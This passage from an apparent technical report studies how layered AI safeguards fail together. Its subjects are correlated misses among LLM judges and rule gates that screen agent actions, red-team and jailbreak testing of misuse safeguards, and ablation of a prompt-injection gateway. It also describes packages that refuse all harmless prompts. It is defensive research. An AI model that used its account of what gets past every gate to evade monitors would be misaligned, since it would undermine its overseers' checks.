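| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | |

Under strict scoring, 19 dangerous actions got past all four judges, while only 7 to 14 got past the rules and a single judge, depending on the judge. At least on these actions, a company with a single judge would have gained more from adding the rules than from adding the other three judges.

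Pairing judges from different companies was not much better than pairing judges from the same company. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and tested it on two of the three collections of actions. Pairing it with each of the original judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers under strict scoring, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

### Better alone, no better together

Yang also tested whether a gate's solo score predicts what it adds. Each possible set of three of the four judges served as a baseline. For each of these four trios, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the trio missed and the added gate caught, then summed the counts, so the same action could count more than once. Under strict scoring, the total was 86 when the rules were added and 22 when the fourth judge was added.

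Yang then extended the rules with a pack written for cloud services, which lowered the rules' solo failure rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The extra catches were the same 86 cases as before. All four judges had already caught almost everything that the pack newly caught. On the collection where the pack had most of its effect, it reduced the number of equivalent layers for the rules combined with each judge. The rules failed less often on their own, but the joint failures had not changed, so the overlap made up a larger share of the remaining misses.

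A poor solo score can mislead in the other direction. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet it caught nine that the trios had missed. Weak measures still aren't a good choice, since the full set of rules had a much better solo score and caught far more. Yang warns against concluding that extra rules never help, because the result concerns one pack and nearly all of the new catches were in one collection. But a single case is enough to show that a developer can improve a measure's test results without making the package safer.

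### When "review" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other gates did so on between 2 and 17. Yang lists five conclusions that depended on how to score those answers:

| Finding about GPT-5.5 or its pairs | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its solo failure rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation (φ) with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
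| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions it adds as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with the other judges | 1.40, 1.40 and 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34 and 1.44 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, although the last two are changes in size. In every case, lenient scoring favors the judge that refers the most actions to a human. The judge deserves that credit only if a human is there to review those actions, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. A company that uses such a judge should therefore state on its claim sheet what happens after a referral. The same judge could be needed in a package with a reviewer but add little in a package without one.

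### How far Yang's result reaches

The actions were fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted to the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and could try to fool the judge with the same text. Yang says that a value near 2 is no protection against an attacker who targets the cases that every gate misses.

The study detected no correlation between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but this does not establish that they fail independently. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang decided to count the rules and a judge as independent only if a miss by the rules changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two. None of the four rule-judge pairs met this test, mostly because there were too few joint failures for a precise estimate. All four passed a looser test, but Yang discarded it because a pair of judges whose failures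 were clearly correlated also passed.

The contrast between rules and judges is clearest when all three collections are pooled. Within each collection the rules are still ahead, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The rules and all three collections also come from Yang's own project. On 558 risky commands from another team's benchmark, every gate missed most of them. Rules paired with a judge were a little under halfway from the floor to independence, while pairs of judges were 11% to 19% of the way.

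Independent failures also don't make up for a high miss rate. The standard rules don't cover cloud and infrastructure actions, and they missed 53% of the dangerous cases in that collection. A gate with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous cases its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

The contrast is more credible because it held when Yang repeated the tests with different versions of the Claude models. The solo failure rates changed a great deal. For example, Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions under lenient scoring, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But under strict scoring, pairs of judges still gave about 1.2 to 1.4 equivalent layers, and rules with a judge gave about 1.9 to 2.2. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a developer could learn which kinds of measure to combine even though the failure rates go out of date with the next model.

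### Shared errors among language models

Studies outside safety work have also found that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

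*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine model judges provided only two effective votes. Together with Yang's findings, these results count against treating a second model as an independent check merely because another company trained it.

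Yang tried to determine whether the judges' errors coincide because some cases are difficult or because the judges share a weakness in how they work. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured it and how "review" was scored. The remainder isn't evidence of a shared weakness, because a better measure of difficulty might explain it too.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem when they tested seven protections around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They attacked each protection separately with 100 harmful requests, repeated this three times, and recorded which requests succeeded. One protection, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, blocked nearly everything, so there were few successful attacks to correlate with the others. Among the other six, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but these correlations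 do not necessarily mean that the protections share weaknesses.

But when they ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model, the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of protections had a correlation distinguishable from that. Much of the correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among the six fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

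These correlations can't be used in the joint-rate identity, which requires both measures to be tested on the same prompts. The attack wrote a new prompt for each protection, so two protections may both fail on the same request even though each would have stopped the prompt that got past the other. The identity also requires that neither measure change what the other receives, but some protections rewrite the prompt before passing it on.

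Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the solo rates also varied with the attack. One filter blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. The classifier that blocked nearly everything let 3% of one attacker's attempts succeed and 19% of another's. A product of solo rates therefore applies only to a particular mix of attacks, and rates from tests with different attacks shouldn't be multiplied. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled package, estimates built from separate measurements were too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

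### Correlations that nobody has measured

For some techniques, nobody has joint-failure data, so we can only reason from theory. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven general conditions under which they might fail. Two train a model on feedback, from humans or from another AI. In a third, two models debate before a human judge. A fourth uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, and a fifth breaks hard tasks into parts that a human can supervise with the help of AI. The sixth changes a model's internal representations, and the seventh builds a "Scientist AI" that answers questions without pursuing goals.

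One of the seven conditions is that developers are unwilling to accept the *safety tax*, which is the money or performance they give up for safety. If competition makes them unwilling, several techniques with a high safety tax could go unused at the same time, however differently they work. Another condition is a sudden jump in capabilities beyond what a technique can handle. The paper tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation.

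This theoretical analysis can't supply a value for φ. A condition counts as a failure mode if it brings a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques could share a failure mode and still fail on different occasions when the condition arises. Comparing failure modes is more useful for deciding what to study. The paper argues that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails somewhat more often if its failures overlap less with other techniques' failures. Trained refusals in the invented example are one such measure.

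Other authors assume values for correlations they have not measured. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots and estimates how often an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation would get past four of them. Drawing on published work, Patil assumes that these four layers let through 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of such attacks, so 0.045% would get past all four if the layers failed independently. Because several of the layers analyse meaning in similar ways and may fail together, Patil adds a correlation factor between 0 and 1. The combined rate rises to 0.8% with a factor of 0.3, 3.5% with 0.5 and 8.2% with 0.7.

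The highest of these figures is impossible under Patil's assumptions. An attack has to get past all four layers, and one of them, human review, lets through only 5%, so the joint rate can't be more than 5%. The formula Patil gives for these figures actually yields about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. Even the corrected figures depend almost entirely on the correlation factor, which Patil describes as an estimate that needs measurement.

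Patil's simulation doesn't settle the question. It tested a slightly different set of four layers, with an input filter in place of human review. The set missed 27.1% of 716 attacks of many kinds, but none of the 40 gradual ones. With only 40 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on gradual attacks runs from 0 to 9%, which includes every estimate from 0.045% to 8.2%.

Multiplication is still useful for finding gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which a model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the failure rates gives 6%, an estimate that relies on the measures failing independently. In the same example, some users try to retrieve documents they have no right to see. The model and both filters let all of these requests through, while access control on the documents lets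 through only 2%. The product is therefore 2%, and it is exact whatever the correlations are, because three measures that stop nothing can't change what the fourth lets through. If the company's threshold for such requests is below 100%, that package needs access control, and testing each measure alone is enough to show this.

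## Testing whether the whole package is sufficient

A measure can be needed only within a sufficient package, so the invented company has to test the whole package before it judges any part. If the true rate for trained refusals plus the output filter (A + B) were 12 harmful completions per 1,000 misuse attempts instead of 8, the company would exceed its threshold of 10 with or without the filter, so the filter would not be needed within that package, however many attacks it stopped.

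To test the whole package, the company must attack all the measures together, enough times to rule out luck. It must also justify its threshold, which is arbitrary in the invented example.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how a hypothetical developer could connect its tests to real-world harm. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with the safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. The package consists of refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for people who report ways around the safeguards, and daily updates that close the gaps these people find.

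The attacker in this case is a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An *attempt* is a project on which the novice spends more than two weeks, whereas the invented company counts each try as an attempt. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. They keep the requests from the staff who build the safeguards so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the test.

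A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may word them as they like, take them in any order and use any resource a novice could obtain. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each member's results give a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Real bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer lets the testers continue and adds the time they would have lost to each ban. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

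The developer feeds the curves into an *uplift model*, which calculates how much risk the assistant adds to what exists without it. The risk in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, and compares the difference with T. For the protected assistant, the chance of success comes from the equation

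p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. With the safeguards, the novice makes the same progress as without them, but later.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten novices a year each try for 100 days, and that each has a 1% chance of success without the assistant. With the unprotected assistant, they make one useful request a day, and their chance of success is 0.05 percentage points multiplied by the number of requests, or 5% after 100 days. Evading the safeguards adds 1.5 days per request, so they can make only 40 requests in 100 days and their chance is 2%. The expected number of successes per year is then 0.1 without the assistant, 0.5 with the unprotected one and 0.2 with the protected one, so the safeguards cut the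 uplift from 0.4 to 0.1. If T corresponds to an uplift of 0.05 successes a year, the package is still insufficient, and evasion would have to take about 2.3 days per request to make it sufficient.

Nobody can tell how much of the risk comes from the assistant unless they subtract the risk that would exist without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. The invented company's count of harmful completions also lacks this baseline.

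No test can determine T. The hypothetical developer converts its own risk levels, such as "high", into numbers. It then commits to reducing the protected assistant's risk to that of an unprotected model at some lower level. How much risk that level should allow is a policy decision.

### Which steps are assumptions

| Step | What the developer measures | What it assumes or asks experts to judge |
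|---|---|---|
| Choosing the attacker | What the unprotected model can do | Only novices following one known route could push the risk over T |
| Writing the requests | | The set resembles what novices would ask |
| Evading the safeguards | Red-team time per fulfilled request | Testers are at least as capable as novices; the model behaves the same in tests and in use |
| Adding bans | Time to get around identity checks | How much illegal methods, which testers cannot use, would help |
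| Estimating harm | Results of dangerous-capability tests | Number and length of attempts, chance of success, damage |

Only the third and fourth rows involve attacks on the measures. The uplift model adds six assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that novices would send the protected assistant the same requests in the same order. According to the safety case, some of the six are false, but a developer can make all six conservative.

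That is hard to do for the assumption that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which implies that the number of attempts and the damage are the same with and without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats both as things AI can change, since it may let attackers launch more attacks and go after more valuable targets. If the protected assistant in the invented example drew in 20 novices a year instead of 10, the expected successes would double to 0.4 and the uplift would triple to 0.3, even with the same red-team results. A developer can allow for this by choosing a higher value of a, but someone has to guess how much higher.

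The safety case describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model is still more useful than a bare count, because a reader who doubts the number of attempts can change it and see whether the package stays under T. If a small change in an unmeasured number changes whether the package stays under T, the developer hasn't shown that the package is sufficient.

### Keeping the claim true after release

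Once the assistant is public, many more people look for ways around its safeguards, and they share what they find. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working throughout the deployment. The team follows social media and black markets and may buy methods there, as a novice could. The developer then reruns the uplift model with the new results. If the forecast shows risk rising towards T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

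The month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need to respond. To check that it is short enough, the safety case simulates a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets any request answered, suddenly making the protected assistant as useful as the unprotected one. With the example's parameters, the risk takes three months to cross T because novices need time to turn answers into harm, so a response within one month is early enough. It would be too late if a few days or a handful of requests were enough to cause the harm, and the safety case leaves such threats to future work.

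Continued testing and the promise to respond are therefore measures in the package. If a developer dropped them after release, the argument that the package is sufficient would no longer apply.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The hypothetical red team attacks almost everything at once, but the developer adds the cost of bans afterwards. Building the whole estimate that way, from separate tests of each measure, would be cheaper. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose experiment on seven safeguards supplied some of the correlations discussed earlier, tested how well this works. They separate three quantities:

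- **Shared behaviours.** Testers attack each safeguard separately and record which harmful requests, or *behaviours*, they can get answered. The overlap shows whether the same behaviours are reachable past each safeguard.
- **Shared inputs.** Testers send identical prompts to every safeguard and record which prompts get past more than one. The joint-rate formula requires this kind of data.
- **The assembled residual.** Testers attack the complete package and record what still succeeds.

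Only the third is the failure rate of the package. The attacker was an automated search that adapted to the defenses it faced, and a separate model graded the answers. Three runs on the same 100 requests gave 300 attempts per safeguard or package. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat. Both it and Vicuna-7B date from 2023 and are very small by current standards, and all the attacks were single messages. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current products, and the comparisons between methods of estimating them are more informative.

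For the shared inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent every safeguard the 800 prompts that their attacks on Vicuna had produced. Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own answer to at least 770 of them. Two of these four blocked nothing, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the unprotected model. Without the unprotected model in the comparison, the two safeguards would have appeared to share a weakness.

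A safeguard can also block many prompts while adding little protection. On Llama-2, a detector that reads the model's internal states blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Its failures still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because almost none of the prompts it blocked would have worked on that model anyway.

### What got through the assembled package

| Package | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured on the assembled package | Best single safeguard |
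|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama-2, all seven safeguards | 0.3% | 0 of 300 | 1.3% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The prediction is the share of requests that succeeded against every safeguard when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each one separately. It already takes the observed overlap into account, so it should be better than multiplying solo rates. It was still too low for both six-safeguard packages. On Vicuna, a developer relying on it would have expected the package to improve on its best member by 17 percentage points, and the actual improvement was 7. (With the guard model, the classifier that blocked nearly everything, there were too few successes to compare.)

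They also combined safeguards into four pairs on Vicuna, and no pair let through less than its better member alone. For example, one pair let through 72.3%, while its better member let through 72.0%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, which separate tests can't detect. Chance probably explains part of it too. Their attack succeeded against unprotected Vicuna on about 74% of requests, but the successful requests varied between runs. Given the correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). So if two safeguards did nothing, a tester who attacked each separately and counted the requests that succeeded both times would predict a 67% success rate against the package, when the real rate is 74%. Each added safeguard would lower the prediction further, because a request counts only if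 the attack succeeds in every separate test, while an attack on the assembled package has to succeed only once.

Results for a whole package can be fragile. An earlier version of *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite error for six safeguards without the guard. Separate attacks predicted that 19% of requests would get through, but none did in a direct attack on the assembled package. That version also concluded that the safeguards failed together because they all surrounded the same model. The current version corrects a flaw that let supposedly separate attacks share their random choices, and it withdraws that explanation because most of the correlation between failures reflects how hard each request is. A developer who had read only the earlier version might have trusted the six-safeguard package far too much.

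The results also depended on the attacker. One attacker got 19% of its attempts past the guard model, compared with 3% for the first attacker, even though it was much weaker in general. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, against 720 for the first, and succeeded against unprotected Vicuna only 22% of the time instead of 74%. The other six safeguards looked better against it. A developer who tests only with the attacker that does best against the unprotected model could therefore miss the one that does best against the package. The 2.3% figure for all seven safeguards comes from the first attacker, and the guard provides nearly all of that package's protection.

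### Refusing harmless requests

A test of sufficiency should include harmless requests, because a chatbot could pass a test of safety alone by refusing everything. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each Vicuna safeguard separately on the same 100 harmless prompts. For 60 of them, at least one safeguard refused, so the predicted false refusal rate for the whole package was 60%. The package actually refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which can cause the model or another safeguard to refuse a request it would otherwise have accepted. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the predicted rate was 90% and the actual rate was 99.5%.

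The package of seven measures on Llama-2 stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts, so no company could sell it. Its failure rate would meet almost any threshold for harm, so if the developer's top claim mentions only harm, the package would count as sufficient and several of its measures might count as needed. The claim should therefore also limit false refusals, tested on the same assembled package with the same settings. Otherwise the developer could meet the safety threshold with strict settings and then release the product with looser ones.

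### How many attempts are enough

The invented company's testers counted 8 harmful completions in 1,000 attempts against A + B. Another 1,000 attempts might give 5 or 13. To claim that the true rate is under 10, the company needs an *upper confidence bound*. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate p that solves

P(x or fewer failures in n attempts, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

where x is the number of failures observed. If the true rate were any higher than this, so low a count would turn up less than 5% of the time. This is one side of the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The better-known formula based on the bell curve can fail when events are rare, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities,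 with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes in reviewing work on medical risks.

With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 attempts, p is 0.99%, so 300 attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation, p ≈ 3/n.

A lower bound on a package's risk shows that the package is insufficient only if the bound is above the threshold.

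| Package (invented example) | Failures in 1,000 attempts | Lower bound per 1,000 | Upper bound per 1,000 | Verdict at a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 6 | 2.6 | 11.8 | Not settled |
| A + B | 8 | 4.0 | 14.4 | Not settled |
| A + C | 9 | 4.7 | 15.7 | Not settled |
| B + C | 15 | 9.3 | 23.0 | Not settled |
| B | 20 | 13.3 | 28.9 | Insufficient |

The 1,000 attempts show that the output filter (B) is insufficient alone, as are the other two measures, which did worse. The attempts don't settle whether any package of two or three measures is sufficient. Even B + C, the pair that seemed to fail, might have a true rate just under 10.

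The claim that the output filter is needed within A + B requires that the package miss the threshold without the filter and meet it with the filter. The evidence for the first part is strong, since refusals alone gave 80 failures, with a lower bound of about 66. The second part remains unproven. To prove it with 1,000 attempts, the testers would have to see no more than 4 failures. If the rate stayed at 8 per 1,000, they would need about 7,000 attempts to bring the upper bound under 10 per 1,000. The company could also improve the package, which might take less work than testing it so thoroughly.

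These bounds assume independent attempts, but repeated attempts at the same request are not independent. The 300 attacks on the Llama-2 package were 100 requests tried three times each. If a request that failed once always failed, the 300 attacks would amount to only 100 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be about 3% instead of 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within their search budget, not that the success rate is zero.

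The bounds also assume that the testers recognise every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A human annotator checked 618 of the Vicuna study's answers and judged 494 to be harmful, while the automated graders had flagged 402. These answers were mostly ones the main grader had struggled with, so the usual error is probably smaller. But if the invented company's grader undercounted by the same proportion, its 8 failures would really be about 10, and A + B would no longer appear to meet the threshold even before anyone calculated a bound.

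### Attackers who adapt and harms too rare to test

A confidence bound accounts for chance in sampling attacks like those in the test, but not for a change in the attacks. The rate is therefore not a worst case, as Yang says of tests on a fixed set of cases. Suppose one of the 8 successful attacks on A + B works every time, and its inventor publishes it. If 100 of the next 1,000 attackers copy it, they all succeed, and the other 900 produce about 7 more harmful completions. The total rises from 8 to about 107, although the package is the same and the original bound was calculated correctly.

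More attempts of the same kind would not have helped. The safety case addresses this problem by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards, giving testers at least the resources of real attackers, and continuing to test after release. The invented company would therefore report how long each of the 8 successes took to find and whether it worked again on other requests, because one success that anyone can reuse is more dangerous than eight that each took a week and worked once. A developer should also report which attackers it used and their search budgets alongside any failure rate, because a clean result is weak evidence if the testers had little chance of finding a flaw.

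For rare harms, the number of attempts becomes the obstacle. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the smallest number of clean trials that can establish a limit. At 95% confidence, it is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − limit)

A limit of 10 per 1,000 requires 299 attempts without a failure. A limit of one per million requires about 3 million, and one per billion, the standard for strong assurance of airliners, requires about 3 billion. Automated attackers might manage 3 million attempts for simple requests, but skilled human testers could not.

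Random sampling is also a poor way to prove that a rare failure is possible, because the lower bound on its probability stays at zero until one occurs. Nazeri and colleagues instead steer a model towards harmful answers to a given prompt and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to the ones they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, however they steer the model. This can show that a model fails a strict limit on that prompt, but not that it meets the limit, since the search may have missed other harmful answers.

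For the rarest and worst harms, a developer has to measure something more frequent and calculate the expected damage from it, as the uplift model does with hours spent evading safeguards. The developer can put a confidence bound on those hours, but has to rely on expert judgement to estimate the number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they might do. Testing the package more often does not make those estimates more certain.

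## Taking one measure away

A developer can test whether a package needs a particular measure by running the package on the same cases with and without that measure. This is a *removal test*, which machine-learning researchers call *ablation*. Each version of the package is an *arm* of the test, and the arms are *matched* if they differ only in that measure.

### How to run a removal test

1. Fix the package and the meaning of "without the measure", as on the claim sheet.
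2. Run the full package twice on the same cases. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some outcomes may change even though the package hasn't. Later results have to stand out from this noise.
3. Run the package without the measure on the same cases, including harmless ones.
4. Count the changed outcomes in both directions.
5. Compare each arm with the threshold. The measure is needed within the package only if the full package meets the threshold and the reduced package misses it.

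In the invented example, the full package (A + B + C) allows 6 harmful completions per 1,000 misuse attempts. Suppose the testers remove each measure in turn and repeat the same 1,000 attempts each time.

| Measure removed (invented example) | Harmful completions | Attempts that newly succeed | Attempts that newly fail | p | Under the threshold of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trained refusals) | 15 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 | No |
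| B (output filter) | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C (input filter) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

Only measure A appears to be needed. The p-values come from the exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases whose outcome changed. If removing a measure made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that nine changes all go the same way is then 2 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.004. With a different 1,000 attempts in each arm, the same totals of 6 and 15 would have given a p-value of about 0.08, so matching the arms makes a small test far more informative.

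A low p-value is evidence that the measure has an effect, but the package might still meet the threshold without it. The confidence bounds calculated earlier show that 1,000 attempts are too few to determine whether any of these three reduced packages meets the threshold, so all three verdicts are provisional.

In real systems, removing a measure often causes some errors and prevents others. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, removed parts of BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to check inputs passing between a language model and its external tools. BARBICAN guards against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. When they deleted its memory of known attack patterns, the gateway missed 258 more attacks but stopped blocking 206 harmless inputs. A tester looking only at overall accuracy would have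 seen a net loss of 52 correct decisions in 25,000 and might have thought the memory did almost nothing. The p-value for this net loss was 0.018, but it rose to 0.09 once they accounted for near-copies among the prompts, which aren't independent cases.

Testers also have to decide what to match between the two arms. Sending identical prompts to both shows how those prompts fare without the measure, but other prompts may work better against the reduced package. For example, an attacker who knows that the output filter is gone no longer has to disguise the answer. The invented claim sheet allows attackers to adapt, so its testers should match the harmful requests, attackers and attack time, but let the attackers write new prompts for each arm.

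### What "without" can mean

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that researchers use the word "ablation" for different operations, and they distinguish four:

- *Deletion* switches a component off. Its inputs then go wherever the rest of the system sends them.
- *Substitution* leaves the component in place but overwrites its answer with a constant, such as "malicious" for every input.
- *Repair* corrects a fault in the component and changes nothing else.
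- *Transplant* puts a different component, usually a stronger one, in the same position.

There are also several ways to delete a component, which differ in what happens to the inputs it would have judged. The system may allow those inputs (*fail-open*), block them unless another rule allows them (*fail-closed*), or handle them with the procedure its programmers wrote for a breakdown (*fallback*).

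For a simple filter, these distinctions hardly matter. If the output filter in the invented example reads every answer and nothing else depends on it, switching it off has the same effect as making it approve everything, and both result in 9 harmful completions. Making it block everything would result in no harmful completions, but users would get no answers at all.

Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model and can't simply be switched off. The figure of 15 without A assumes that the company has a version of the model without refusal training. That version may also differ in other ways, such as following instructions less well, and the test would then measure the effect of those differences along with the effect of the refusals.

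### One stage of a gateway

In BARBICAN, the choice of operation changed the result by more than a factor of ten. The gateway is a *cascade*. Early stages that use little compute settle the obvious inputs and send the borderline ones to an *arbitrator*, a small neural classifier. The gateway releases a borderline input only if the arbitrator classifies it as benign and further conditions hold. Otherwise, it blocks the input.

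Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, through the gateway for each version of the test. With nothing changed, the gateway reproduced its earlier recorded result for every prompt, so they could attribute later differences to their changes. The arbitrator received 7,453 of the prompts.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
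|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, fail-open | 674 | 673 | 1 |
| Deleted, fail-closed | 135 | – | – |
| Deleted, fallback | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Always answers "malicious" | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Always answers "benign" | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Repaired | 55 | 48 | 7 |
| Replaced by a stronger classifier | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The gateway did slightly better when the arbitrator answered "malicious" every time than when it worked normally. A conventional removal test would have credited the arbitrator with catching 673 attacks, because it would have used the gateway's own off switch, which fails open.

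Suppose the gateway had to miss fewer than 20% of attacks. It misses 19.3% with the arbitrator working normally, 24.7% when the arbitrator is off and its inputs are allowed, and 19.2% when the arbitrator always answers "malicious". The gateway needs some rule for the 7,453 inputs sent to the arbitrator, but that rule doesn't have to be a neural network. A single line of code that blocks all of them would also meet the threshold. A developer who used fail-open deletion would wrongly conclude that the gateway needs the arbitrator, because that test removes the rule along with the neural network.

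### Why a better classifier made no difference

The arbitrator's answer can affect only those inputs that the gateway would release after a "benign" answer. The two constant answers led to different decisions on 152 inputs, so no set of answers, however good or bad, could change more than 152 decisions. How much a better arbitrator could improve the gateway also depends on how many of these releasable inputs are harmless. Let h be the number of harmless inputs among them and m the number of attacks. Then

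gain over always answering "malicious" ≤ h

gain over the better of the two constant answers ≤ min(h, m)

In BARBICAN, all 152 releasable inputs were attacks, so h was zero. Even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that always answers "malicious".

Repairing the arbitrator confirmed this. A fault in its tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, had inflated one 29-unit input to 51 units. A classifier's *AUC* is the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input, and guessing gives 0.5. The repair raised the arbitrator's AUC from 0.39 to 0.86, yet the gateway caught 41 fewer attacks without letting through any additional harmless inputs. Almost 97% of what reached the arbitrator was malicious, so nearly any "benign" answer was wrong, and the repaired arbitrator gave that answer twice as often.

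Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a publicly available classifier. It recognised 202 harmless inputs as benign, but the gateway released none of them. Moving the classifier to the earlier stage that decides which inputs reach the arbitrator changed 1,015 decisions, and the gateway caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless inputs. With Prompt Guard 2 in both positions, the gateway got worse, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 81% to 76%. A stage's effect depended far more on its position and the rules around it than on how well it classified.

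The arbitrator had so little influence partly because of the high share of attacks and partly because the gateway's release conditions were so strict. On a separate set of real inputs, fewer than half of those that reached the arbitrator were attacks. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labelled 114 of these inputs as harmless, but the gateway blocked all 114 because of its strict conditions.

Deletion isn't always misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade of public classifiers with a more generous release rule, in which 48% of the inputs reaching the arbitrator were attacks. The arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant answer, and deletion and substitution gave results of similar size. When they shifted the routing so that at least 97% of the arbitrator's inputs were attacks, no arbitrator could have gained more than 80 correct decisions in 3,000 over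 the better constant answer.

In the simulated cascade, a company should look for a better arbitrator. In BARBICAN, it would have to loosen the release rules before a better arbitrator could help, and looser rules could also let attacks through.

The study covers one real gateway in detail, and its authors built both the gateway and the program that generated 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. The gateway caught 81% of attacks on its own benchmark but only 31% of an independent set. The results are therefore better evidence about removal tests than about how much protection such gateways provide. But the limit on what an arbitrator can change follows from the logic of the cascade, so it applies to any system that routes and releases inputs the same way.

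### What published removal tests leave out

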